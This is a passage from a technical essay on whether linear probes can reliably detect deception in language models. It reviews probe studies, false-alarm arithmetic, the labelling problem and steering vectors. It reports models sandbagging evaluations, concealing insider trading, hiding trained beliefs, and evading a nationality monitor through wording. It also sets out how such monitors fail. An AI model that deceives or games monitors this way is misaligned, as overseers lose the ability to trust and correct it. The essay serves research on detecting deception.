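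The table compares the results with the clauses. None of the results proves the completeness clause for concepts that a person could name, and the theorems about hidden layers apply to networks much simpler than a language model.

| Result | Main assumptions | Layer | Nearest clause | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karkada and colleagues | Co-occurrence depends only on distance in time or space | Word embeddings | Geometry; read-out for coordinates | Context and deeper layers |
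| Korchinski and colleagues | Weakly correlated discrete attributes drive co-occurrence | Word embeddings | Geometry | Context and deeper layers |
| Jiang and colleagues | Text determines hidden yes-or-no concepts; very long training | Last | Geometry | Middle layers; finite training |
| Yang and colleagues | Two concepts; linear or infinitely wide networks | Hidden layers | Geometry, usually imperfect | Realistic networks |
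| Marconato and colleagues | Identical output distributions | Last | Read-out, in all models or none | Proof that any model has the property |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Strong diversity; closeness in log-probabilities | Last | Transfer of read-out between models | A bound that is informative for real models |
| Liu and colleagues | Diversity; text nearly reveals the concepts | Last | Read-out and geometry, approximately | Concepts that text leaves uncertain |

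## Would the proof make a deception probe trustworthy?

A deception probe seems to need only one of the guarantee's four clauses, the read-out clause. Several groups have already trained such probes without a theorem, so we can compare what they achieved with what a theorem would add.

### How well the existing probes work

The best-known results come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and tried two training sets. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other consisted of responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

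With the contrasting instructions, the researcher first uses a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The researcher then feeds in the same statement as the model's answer in both cases, for example one that begins "The blue whale is the". Because the words are identical, a probe can tell the two cases apart only by how the instruction changed the activations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, reused this method but left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe could not rely on whether the finished statement was true.

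Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes in more realistic situations, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one, was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it detected 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. They still consider this insufficient as a robust defence. The 1% false-alarm rate also applies only to chat unrelated to deception. The rate could be higher in situations where deception is a concern, because an honest answer to a question about a suspicious trade may resemble a lie more than small talk does.

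Natarajan and colleagues got less encouraging results. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts in the statements, the choice of tokens and the layer. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the wording of the instructions explained 71.0%.

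They then tested the probe with the default instructions on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses. Its AUROC ranged from 0.984, when the model had to convince someone of a falsehood, to 0.374, when the model was under pressure to deny facts it knew. At 0.374, the probe did worse than guessing, usually giving honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers a question about the 737 MAX, but the default probe flags the answer as deceptive.

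Better instructions helped only somewhat. The default probe averaged 0.689 over the ten datasets, and the best single replacement averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset from 16 specialised probes, such as one for concealment or one for lying under pressure, raised the average to 0.797. That figure is optimistic because the choice used the test results. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on one half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, against about 6% by chance.

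As a reference point, the researchers also trained a separate probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the remaining 20%. These probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, which is the most important result for our purposes. It shows that the layer contained a good linear read-out for nearly every kind of deception in the study, including those where the default probe did badly, and that the default training had failed to find it.

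*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that truth probes trained only on contexts in which the model complied had an AUROC near zero at the final layer, while probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts had an AUROC of 1.000 at the same layer. As long as a model answers truthfully, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so a probe can learn either one and look perfect.

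Other studies also trace the differences to the training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes and found that they differed mainly in what their training sets contained. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes for the Gemma 3 models were fragile when their training data was narrow. After he added text in more styles, the probes reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles they had not seen.

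### The argument from theorem to alarm

A developer who has the guarantee and wants to rely on a deception probe would have to argue roughly as follows.

1. Deception, in the sense that matters for safety, has a definite value for every output, and the class $\mathcal{C}$ includes it.
2. At the chosen layer, some linear read-out reports deception with a small average error over the training distribution. (The read-out clause supplies this.)
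3. The probe that the developer trained is such a read-out, or close to one.
4. Because the average error is small, the probe misses few deceptive outputs and most of its alarms are correct.
5. The outputs it monitors in use come from the same distribution.
6. Later training does not change how the activations relate to deception.

Therefore the probe will detect most deception in use, and people can act on its alarms.

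The read-out clause supplies one of the six premises. It presupposes the first, because someone must choose which concept to put into $\mathcal{C}$, and a direction that marks deception in text may not mark the model's own deception. The last two premises concern possible changes to the inputs or the network after the proof. Even if we grant all of these, the developer still has to show that training found the read-out and that a small average error is good enough.

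Even the premise that the clause supplies is stronger than anything in the experiments. Under the clause, a single set of weights $w_c$ works on average over the whole distribution. Natarajan and colleagues needed a different probe for each of their ten datasets, and the success of those probes does not show that such a set of weights exists.

### What existence buys

Learning theory can connect the existence of a read-out with finding one. In the simplest case, some linear probe makes no errors. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for training linear classifiers, then separates the two groups of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. In $d$ dimensions, at most $d+1$ of the examples are enough to determine this boundary, and removing any of the others doesn't move it. *Optimal learning via local entropies and sample compression* (2017) uses this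 fact to derive its error bounds.

Now draw $m+1$ labelled examples at random, set one aside, and train on the other $m$. Each example is equally likely to be the one set aside. The probe can only misclassify it if it is among the $d+1$ that fix the boundary for the full set, because otherwise the boundary is the same with or without it, and the full boundary makes no errors. So

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error}] \le \frac{d+1}{m+1} .$$

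Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 activations per layer. The formula gives about 820,000 labelled examples for an expected error of 1%, and 8.2 million for 0.1%.

This bound is an average over training sets, and a developer might be unlucky. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) proves that an SVM has an error of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once the number of examples is of the order of

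$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta} .$$

If we ignore the constant factors, raising the confidence to 95% adds only about $3/\varepsilon$ examples to the $8{,}192/\varepsilon$ that the dimension requires. The theorem also shows that the order of magnitude cannot be improved for SVMs in general, because some distributions require that many examples.

The argument used existence when it assumed that a boundary without errors was there to be found. Without that assumption, more data brings the developer closer to the best linear probe available, which might be no better than a coin toss. (The read-out clause is slightly weaker than the assumption, because it tolerates a small average error. Learning is still possible in that case, but the usual bounds require more examples.)

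Nobody trains deception probes on 820,000 examples. Natarajan and colleagues trained their default probe on about 200 facts. The bound has to cover the least favourable distribution, and real activations are evidently much easier to learn from. But when there are fewer training examples than dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so a perfect score on the training data is no evidence that the probe has learned the concept. Testing that requires fresh examples.

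Knowing that a linear direction exists is more useful when a probe fails. Without a theorem, if a developer's probe does badly on fresh examples from the training distribution, either the layer does not represent deception linearly or the training data was poor. The read-out clause excludes the first explanation, so the developer would know to look for better labels, more examples or more varied ones, instead of trying another layer or a non-linear probe. Someone who saw only the AUROC of 0.374 might well have concluded that the model had no usable direction for lying under pressure. Natarajan and colleagues could rule this out by experiment, but they needed labelled examples of exactly the deception they wanted to detect. A theorem would have ruled it out before anyone collected those examples.

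### What a test already shows

To certify one particular probe, the developer needs no theorem. They can collect fresh examples at random from the same distribution, label them, and count the errors. If the probe's true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ examples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

With no errors in 3,000 examples, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. The formula doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or on linearity, so the same test works for a non-linear probe, a second language model or a human reader.

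The learning bound requires 8.2 million training examples to guarantee an error of 0.1% in advance, while a test needs 3,000 to confirm it afterwards. If two developers' probes both pass this test, the developers can make the same claim about their error rates, even if only one of them has a proof of the read-out clause. If that developer's probe instead makes 200 errors in 3,000, it is a poor probe, even if the theorem guarantees that better ones exist.

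The test needs new examples with correct labels, and the developer must not adjust the probe after seeing the results. Small tests also prove little. Natarajan and colleagues' smallest dataset has 54 responses, which leaves about 11 for testing. Even a perfect result on 11 examples is compatible with an error rate of 24%.

### The dispute over whether testing is enough

Some interpretability researchers think safety work should rely on tests of this kind rather than wait for a deeper understanding of networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why one of the larger teams in the field gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team now judges its methods on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal, and tries the simplest methods first, including probes.

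One of the team's reasons is a failed prediction about sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into a large number of directions in the hope that each one has a meaning. The team expected probes built on these directions to generalise better than ordinary probes because they would be easier to interpret, but they mostly did not. The hope behind sparse autoencoders is close to our completeness clause, so this result is a warning against expecting too much practical benefit from theory. The team also warns against trusting its own proxies too much, because a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception entirely.

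Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) take the pragmatic approach in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the work informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. They trained on only 3,175 examples but measured false alarms and misses separately on nine test sets, which included 33,132 short, harmless prompts. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of the short, harmless prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks.

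This probe is nonlinear. It passes the activations through a small neural network and gives some tokens more weight than others. A plain linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 13.7% of the short attacks and 99% of those in very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose between designs by comparing test errors, regardless of whether the concept had a direction.

Boxo objects that this kind of success does not carry over to deception. In *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, he argues that pragmatic tools only postpone the work of understanding a model until somebody has to validate the tool. A cybersecurity expert can tell from a prompt whether it asks for an attack, but telling whether a model is deceiving someone or has merely produced text that looks deceptive may require knowing something about its internal reasoning, which the probe was supposed to reveal.

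The usual workarounds have their own problems. If researchers instruct a model to deceive, the probe may learn to recognise the instruction. If they instead train a model to have a known bad habit (a "model organism"), they have to show that it misbehaves for the intended reason. They also need harmless models for comparison, and a probe could separate the two kinds of model by differences in the length, style or language of their answers, without detecting deception. Boxo accepts probes for tasks such as detecting jailbreaks, where people can judge the text itself. He also allows that extensive behavioural tests may turn out to be good enough for deception.

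A commenter on the post replied that mechanistic understanding also has to be validated by behavioural evidence, and that pragmatic methods are at least as good at producing it. Some uses of a probe require neither the understanding nor the evidence. For example, a developer can use one to block the riskiest actions, or to make the model try again, without settling whether each action was deceptive. The commenter admits that it is frightening to deploy a tool without being able to check whether it works in deployment, but thinks that doing so probably reduces risk a little.

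The proof would not settle this dispute by itself. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* expresses the hope that ambitious interpretability could produce actual guarantees, for example that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and sees no pragmatic equivalent. The read-out clause gives a much weaker guarantee. It compares a probe with the true value $c(x)$ and takes that value as given, whereas Boxo's difficulty is that nobody knows $c(x)$ for real outputs. Stating the theorem would require a precise definition of deception, which could help with labelling, but only if people can apply it to an actual output. A definition in terms of what the model believes would leave them with the same problem.

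The pragmatists seem right that testing a given probe provides better evidence for it than an existence proof does. Boxo also seems right that a test for deception is only as reliable as its labels. The proof would not supply those labels, so both sides could accept it and still disagree.

### When deception is rare

The remaining premise, that a small average error is good enough, fails for rare concepts, as we saw with the probe that always answers "absent". If a model deceives in one output out of 100,000, such a probe is wrong on only 0.001% of outputs, one hundredth of a 0.1% tolerance. The read-out clause would therefore be true even if the network contained no information about deception.

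A random test has the same weakness. A random sample of 3,000 outputs has only a 3% chance of containing even one deceptive output, so the silent probe will most likely pass without an error and receive the same certificate as a good probe. The developer would have to label about ten million random outputs to collect 100 deceptive ones.

Now take a probe that does work, with 95% detection and 1% false alarms, as in the lower end of the results of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Let $r$ be the rate of deception, $t$ the share of deceptive outputs that the probe detects, and $f$ the share of honest outputs that it flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

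$$\frac{r\,t}{r\,t + (1-r)\,f} .$$

Out of ten million outputs, 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 honest ones, which is 99,999. Only 95 of its 100,094 alarms are correct, or about one in 1,050.

The probe is still useful. A flagged output has a one in 1,050 chance of being deceptive, compared with one in 100,000 for outputs overall, and the developer has to examine 100,000 outputs instead of ten million. Kramár and colleagues save money similarly by using a probe for the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model. But a single alarm would not be reasonable grounds for shutting down a system or accusing it of scheming.

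Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. As a rough guide, suppose the scores of honest and deceptive outputs follow two bell curves of the same width. Raising the threshold enough to cut the false-alarm rate of the probe above from 1% to one in 100,000 would lower its detection rate from 95% to about 38%, and about 28% of its alarms would be correct.

Real scores can be less favourable than that. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 and detected 56.8% of the cases with the threshold set for 2% false alarms, but only 18.9% at 1%. If the scores had followed bell curves, detection would have fallen only to about 46%. The AUROC barely reflects this drop because it averages over all thresholds, while a monitor for rare events has to use an extreme one.

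A developer therefore has to state which errors matter and how much. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman argues more generally that the pragmatic programme's calls for concrete tasks will not settle what works until researchers formalise what a concrete task is. Kramár and colleagues did this for their probe by weighting three error rates in an overall score: 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity.

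A theorem could treat the errors separately as well. In place of one average, it would state that there are weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ with

$$P\big(w_c\cdot h(x)+b_c \le 0 \;\big|\; c(x)=1\big) \le \varepsilon_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\big(w_c\cdot h(x)+b_c > 0 \;\big|\; c(x)=0\big) \le \varepsilon_0 .$$

The bound on the left limits the share of deceptive outputs that the read-out misses, however rare those outputs are. The silent probe misses all of them, so it no longer qualifies. The averaged version would need a far smaller tolerance to guarantee the same. An average error of $\varepsilon$ allows a miss rate of up to $\varepsilon/r$, so to cap the miss rate at 5% when $r$ is one in 100,000, $\varepsilon$ would have to be one in two million, 2,000 times stricter than 0.1%.

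Separate bounds solve the problem of false alarms only if $\varepsilon_0$ is about as small as the rate of deception. With $\varepsilon_1$ at 5% and $\varepsilon_0$ at one in 100,000, about half of the alarms would be correct. A developer could check both figures for a particular probe without a theorem, at 95% confidence each, by finding no false alarms in 300,000 honest outputs and no misses in 59 deceptive ones. Honest outputs are plentiful, but it would be hard to find 59 representative cases of deception that everyone agrees are real.

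## Does a direction for deception in text mark the model's own deceiving?

Training text contains a lot of deception, including liars in novels, frauds in newspaper reports, and bluffing in poker manuals. A network that predicts such text well probably represents who is deceiving whom, and under the guarantee it would do so linearly. But these deceivers are people and characters in the text, while a safety claim is about the model. For example, a model predicting the next word of *Othello* can represent Iago deceiving Othello without deceiving anyone itself.

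Let $c_{\text{text}}(x)$ be 1 if the text $x$ describes or shows someone deceiving someone else, and let $c_{\text{self}}(x)$ be 1 if the model is deceiving the person it is writing for. The class $\mathcal{C}$ could contain both. However, people wrote most of the training text, and a model that only predicts their next word has nobody to deceive, so $c_{\text{self}}$ is 0 for almost all of it. The silent probe, which always outputs "absent", then satisfies the read-out clause for $c_{\text{self}}$, so a useful theorem would have to be about $c_{\text{text}}$.

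To base a safety claim on that theorem, a developer needs a further premise, which is that the model represents its own deceiving along the same direction as a character's. If $w$ and $b$ are the read-out for $c_{\text{text}}$, the premise is that for some small $\delta$

$$P\big(w\cdot h(x)+b>0 \;\big|\; c_{\text{self}}(x)=1\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

We will call this the shared-direction premise. The guarantee does not imply it. If it is true, the probe will respond the same way when the model writes a story about a con man at a user's request as when the model itself deceives. The premise limits missed deception, but to avoid false alarms the developer would also need a read-out for whether the deceiver is the model or a character in the story.

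### Levels of deception

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another entity in order to bring about some outcome. A model that makes an honest mistake does not meet this definition, and neither does one that knowingly says something false without meaning to mislead.

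They distinguish three levels of deception, adapted from a framework for animals. In passive deception, the deceiver cannot stop, like a stick insect whose body looks like a twig. Conditioned deception is a response to a cue, as when a threatened opossum plays dead. A model that developers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably an example of conditioned deception, since it need not be trying to make Alice believe anything. In complex or tactical deception, the deceiver acts in order to affect someone else's mind. A poker player bluffs so that an opponent will fold, and a model might do badly on an evaluation because it reasons that developers will then deploy it.

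The same behaviour can fit more than one level. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. It may understand that it has fooled its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests conditioning.

The same question arises for models. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues would guess that this was a habit rather than a plan, because the training environment was so narrow, but they think it would take further investigation to know. They also see no reason to assume that the levels of deception share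 internal mechanisms, so a perfect detector of tactical deception might miss habitual deception entirely.

### The labelling problem

Testing the shared-direction premise requires examples for which we know the value of $c_{\text{self}}$. Models trained to be honest assistants rarely deceive on request in their own voice, so researchers usually place them in a fictional scenario. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent at a facility that has had an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but added narration about the agent's rigid posture and adrenaline. MASK would label this dishonest, although it reads like an author writing a scene. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would most likely write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety or machine learning researcher,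 but it rarely guessed this for prompts from real users.

They have the same doubt about the insider-trading scenario on which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes. In it, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha. A probe that detects Alpha's lie may be reading only $c_{\text{text}}$, so a high AUROC there does not support the premise.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then called itself Qwen, which looks like a lie because it calls itself Gemini elsewhere. Telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity after a MASK prompt. The same instruction also worked after a prompt that said "Pretend you are Qwen", but it usually failed after the plain Qwen prompt. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain prompt had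 probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case it was answering honestly.

They consider five ways around these problems. The first is to look for statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its intent. Such statements are easier to elicit, but the label still depends on what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a line of fiction counts as false. The second is to take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A written plan to deceive settles the label, but a detector developed on such cases may detect only deception that the model puts into words. The third is to fine-tune a model to hold a known false belief. This does not always work, and checking whether it worked involves the same difficulties as checking any other belief.

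The fourth option is to study agents in realistic settings, where their actions can contradict their words. These cases have more competing explanations, and Smith and colleagues thought in 2025 that models might not yet deceive strategically in such settings. There may be more material now, since *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* cites an August 2026 incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute as a case of AI socially engineering real people. Somebody would still have to work out which level of deception the incident involved. The last option is to train a detector on simple cases and hope that it generalises to complex ones. It might, but nobody could demonstrate this without good examples of the complex cases.

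### When is an internal state a belief?

Most of these difficulties are about what the model believes. Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a system if doing so helps to predict its behaviour, whether or not anything inside it represents that belief. On this view, a proof about directions could miss some beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, prefer to look inside the model, because its behaviour gives less evidence of belief than a person's does. For example, one can't pay a model for accurate forecasts. They propose four conditions that a belief-like representation can meet to different degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

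In some cases, the read-out clause sets the wrong standard for accuracy, although it seems to provide accuracy directly. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on questions where the model should know the answer, whereas the clause compares the probe with the truth on every statement, including whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars. When the model is wrong, a probe that tracks the truth misreports the model's belief, and a developer who relied on it would mistake an honest error for a lie. Truth may also coincide with what most people believe in the training data.

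Coherence requires consistent answers across logical combinations and rephrasings. If a probe is wrong on 2% of statements and on 2% of their negations, it contradicts itself on at most 4% of the pairs, so a small error implies some coherence. This would improve on some early probes that Herrmann and Levinstein tested, which were over 80% accurate on common facts but fell to between 40 and 60% when negated sentences were added. Negation is common in ordinary text, so such probes would not satisfy a read-out clause with a small tolerance.

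Uniformity means that the same decoding works across subjects. The clause is strongest on this requirement, because it uses one set of weights for the whole training distribution. But it limits only the average error, so with a tolerance of 1%, the probe may be wrong about every statement in a domain that makes up 0.5% of the text. A model's statements about its own knowledge and plans make up far less of the text than that.

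The fourth condition, use, sounds like the use clause but is more demanding. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends a newspaper, this is evidence that the model had been using a belief. The use clause requires only that pushing along a direction puts more of the concept into the output, so a direction for deception would satisfy it if the push made the model write a story about a con man.

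Even a perfect read-out of belief would not give a linear read-out of lying. Let $b$ be $+1$ if the model believes a statement and $-1$ if it believes the opposite, and let $s$ be $+1$ if it asserts the statement and $-1$ if it denies it. The model lies when $b$ and $s$ differ. A linear score $\beta b + \sigma s + \gamma$ that detects lies has to be positive for both kinds of lie and negative for both kinds of honest answer:

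$$\beta-\sigma+\gamma>0,\quad -\beta+\sigma+\gamma>0,\qquad \beta+\sigma+\gamma<0,\quad -\beta-\sigma+\gamma<0 .$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $\gamma>0$, and adding the last two gives $\gamma<0$, so no such score exists. A developer could still read $b$ and $s$ separately and compare them. One direction could mark lying only if the network itself computed whether $b$ and $s$ differ and stored the result.

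### Does the network use one direction for both?

Whether a direction for deception in text also marks the model's own deceiving is an empirical question. Smith and colleagues argue that a detector can generalise only if some consistent mechanism underlies the cases it is supposed to detect. Detection would be easiest if a single feature were active in every deception. At the other extreme, a model could look up every response in an enormous table, and a probe would find nothing in common among the stored lies.

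A more realistic hard case is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another's attack. The program may have no component for discovered attacks, because it finds each one through a general search for good moves. Suppose it also annotates other people's games, and the proof guarantees that it has a perfect direction for "discovered attack" when it does so. Its own moves could still come from the search alone. In that case, we could learn nothing about its next move from a probe on that direction.

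Some evidence suggests that a fault in a model's own conduct shares machinery with lying in an assigned role. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Across seven models, the heads most active when a model agreed with a user's false claim tended to be the most active when it lied on instruction, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.93. The overlap among the top heads ranged from 25 of 34 in Qwen3-8B to 10 of 40 in Phi-4, when chance would give about one. But one head can write different vectors on different tasks, so shared heads do not establish a shared direction.

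Steering provides another kind of evidence. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) steered Llama 3.3 70B using features with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". The model scored 0.44 on a truthfulness benchmark with these features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, so features with deception-related labels affect how truthfully it answers ordinary questions. However, another feature in the set was labelled as being about the assistant playing a character, and amplifying it may only have produced a less truthful character.

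Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, come closest to testing the premise itself. They had models play deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They subtracted the average activations for the honest roles from those for the deceptive roles to get a persona direction, and tested it on lies from a benchmark. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the best version of this direction ranked lies better on average than a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions.

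In the benchmark's most relevant lies, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although researchers have shown that it knows. The benchmark lists the reason for these lies as "inherent", whereas the prompts in several other datasets encourage lying. One persona direction, built from roles that deny what they know, flagged 88% of these lies but also 95% of the honest denials, so it was evidently detecting denials rather than lies.

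To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the responses that read exactly "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The three main persona directions had AUROCs between 0.712 and 0.721, above the chance level of 0.5. But 95% of random directions fell in a range that reached 0.733, presumably because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions. On Llama, then, a direction built from deceptive characters separated the model's lies from its honest answers no better than some random directions did.

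Al Zami and colleagues had more success with a knowledge direction. An AI assistant wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and the researchers placed the same denials after all of them. The knowledge direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets. On the identical denials, it scored 0.793 for Llama and 0.840 for Mistral, both above the random range. It scored slightly above the range for Qwen but not for Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies. Because the questions also differed, the researchers do not claim to have established that the direction tracks knowledge. If it does, it supplies the belief half of the mismatch, and a developer could use it without a direction for deception.

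Other experiments suggest that ordinary role-play changes what a model says but has little effect on what it represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama play historical figures and scored statements with a truth probe, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1. Fine-tuning the model to speak as a historical figure raised the scores of false beliefs from that figure's period by only 0.05. But with emergent misalignment, where narrow training makes a model behave badly in general, the scores of false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

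*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* describes a similar test with 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther. True and false answers appear under the same character's prompt, so a probe can't use the prompt to tell them apart. The AUROC of one probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fell from 0.862 to 0.438. A new probe stayed at 0.976 because its training data included cases where the instructions required a false answer. This is good evidence for a linear read-out of what the default assistant would consider true. But the new probe is designed to flag even a flat-earther's sincere opinions as lies, so it doesn't show whether the model is trying to deceive anyone.

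The clearest evidence against the premise comes from models trained to conceal something. Cooney's *Did you lie?* (2026) reports on 13 such models, whose hidden beliefs Cooney confirmed from their chains of thought. All the detectors got better at catching lies requested by a prompt as models became more capable, but those that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on the 13 trained models. A judge that read the chain of thought remained fairly accurate, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there. These failures show that a detector's success on requested lies is weak evidence that it will catch trained concealment. They do not refute the premise, since the probes may have learned a poor direction from their training data.

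### An experiment to separate the readings

A better experiment would independently vary the deception in the text and the model's own deception. Researchers would train the probe only on human-written stories, then test it in four situations.

| | The model is honest with its user | The model deceives its user |
|---|---|---|
| The text shows no deception | It says it does not know an answer, and it doesn't | It says the same words but knows the answer |
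| The text shows deception | It writes a scene about a con man, as requested | It writes the same scene and knowingly passes it off as a true account |

They would then fit the probe's score with

$$w\cdot h(x)+b = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{text}}\,c_{\text{text}}(x) + \beta_{\text{self}}\,c_{\text{self}}(x) + \text{noise} .$$

If the direction marks only deception in text, $\beta_{\text{self}}$ is zero. Under the shared-direction premise, both coefficients should be positive, and $\beta_{\text{self}}$ should be large compared with the noise. The wording should match across each row, as in the tests with identical denials.

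Filling the right-hand column requires models that really are deceiving. The best available candidates are models like Cooney's, whose beliefs researchers have confirmed. To check that a model isn't deceiving merely out of habit, the experimenters could tell it that its user already knows the truth. If the deception is tactical, the model would then have no reason to continue, and both the deception and the probe's score should fall.

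A causal test would take a vector from role-played deception and add it to the model's activations when the prompt is neutral, as *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) describes. The test should check whether the model then misleads its user about something that matters to the task, because output that merely sounds deceptive would also fit a direction that represents only deception in text. Researchers could also remove the direction from a model that conceals a belief. If the concealment continues, it does not depend on that direction.

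Smith and colleagues suggest a way to avoid labels. Two equally good players of a game that rewards lying should each win half the time. If one is given the detector and starts to win more often, the detector is picking up something useful. The test would need several different games, because in a game like Werewolf the detector might only learn to recognise who has been dealt the werewolf role.

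The two columns of the table may not separate cleanly in practice. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports experiments in which a simulated character had one objective and the model had another, and both objectives influenced the model's behaviour. A character who was supposed to maximise profit kept concealing more even when concealment worked against profit. The experiments identified no deceptive objective of the model's own. A clear result for one network also might not carry over to another. The persona direction of Al Zami and colleagues, tested on denials of hazardous knowledge, ranked most lies above honest answers in Llama but reversed the order in Qwen.

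## Would the proof show that a steering vector changes what it names and nothing else?

A developer who steers a model expects to change one aspect of its behavior and leave the rest the same. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which adding a vector works because representations are linear, and causally separable concepts don't interfere because they are at right angles. Steering would then be lossless and safe. This is a claim about the use clause, and an accurate probe does not establish that clause or even identify which vector to add.

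### Adding the probe by mistake

In the toy network, being French adds $(1,0)$ to the activations, being formal adds $(1,1)$, and the French probe has the weights $(1,-1)$. Suppose a developer assumes that the probe has found "the French direction" and adds its weights to the activations. In terms of the two concepts, this vector is

$$(1,-1) = 2\,(1,0) - 1\,(1,1) ,$$

so it raises French by 2 and lowers formality by 1. A formal English sentence at $(1,1)$ moves to $(2,0)$, which is casual and twice as French as any French sentence. The developer would see the French probe's score rise by 2 and might conclude that the steering worked perfectly. Adding half the vector doesn't solve the problem, because it raises French by 1 and still lowers formality by 0.5.

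Garg and colleagues call $(1,0)$ the representation vector of French and $(1,-1)$ its probe vector. For accurate read-outs, each probe vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the *other* concepts, but it need not be close to the representation vector of its own. To show how far apart they can be, Garg and colleagues take unit vectors $c_1,\dots,c_m$, $a^*$ and $b^*$ that are all nearly perpendicular to each other. They give concept $i$ the representation vector $a_i$ and the probe vector $b_i$, where

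$$a_i = c_i + \lambda a^* , \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda b^* .$$

The product $b_i\cdot a_j$ is about 1 if $i=j$ and about 0 otherwise, so every probe works. But adding the probe vector $b_i$ to the activations changes the read-out of concept $j$ by $b_j\cdot b_i$, which is about $1+\lambda^2$ for the intended concept and $\lambda^2$ for every other one. With $\lambda = 10$, the read-out of the intended concept rises by about 101 and the others by about 100. A developer who steers with a perfect deception probe could therefore change the read-outs of all the concepts about equally.

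They also prove that this can't happen if the vectors are short. If every representation and probe vector has length at most $\gamma$ and the read-out error is at most $\varepsilon$, the cosine between a concept's two vectors is at least $(1-\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$. For $\gamma = 1$ and a tiny error, the two vectors are nearly identical. But the read-out clause doesn't limit these lengths, so it allows the two vectors to point in very different directions.

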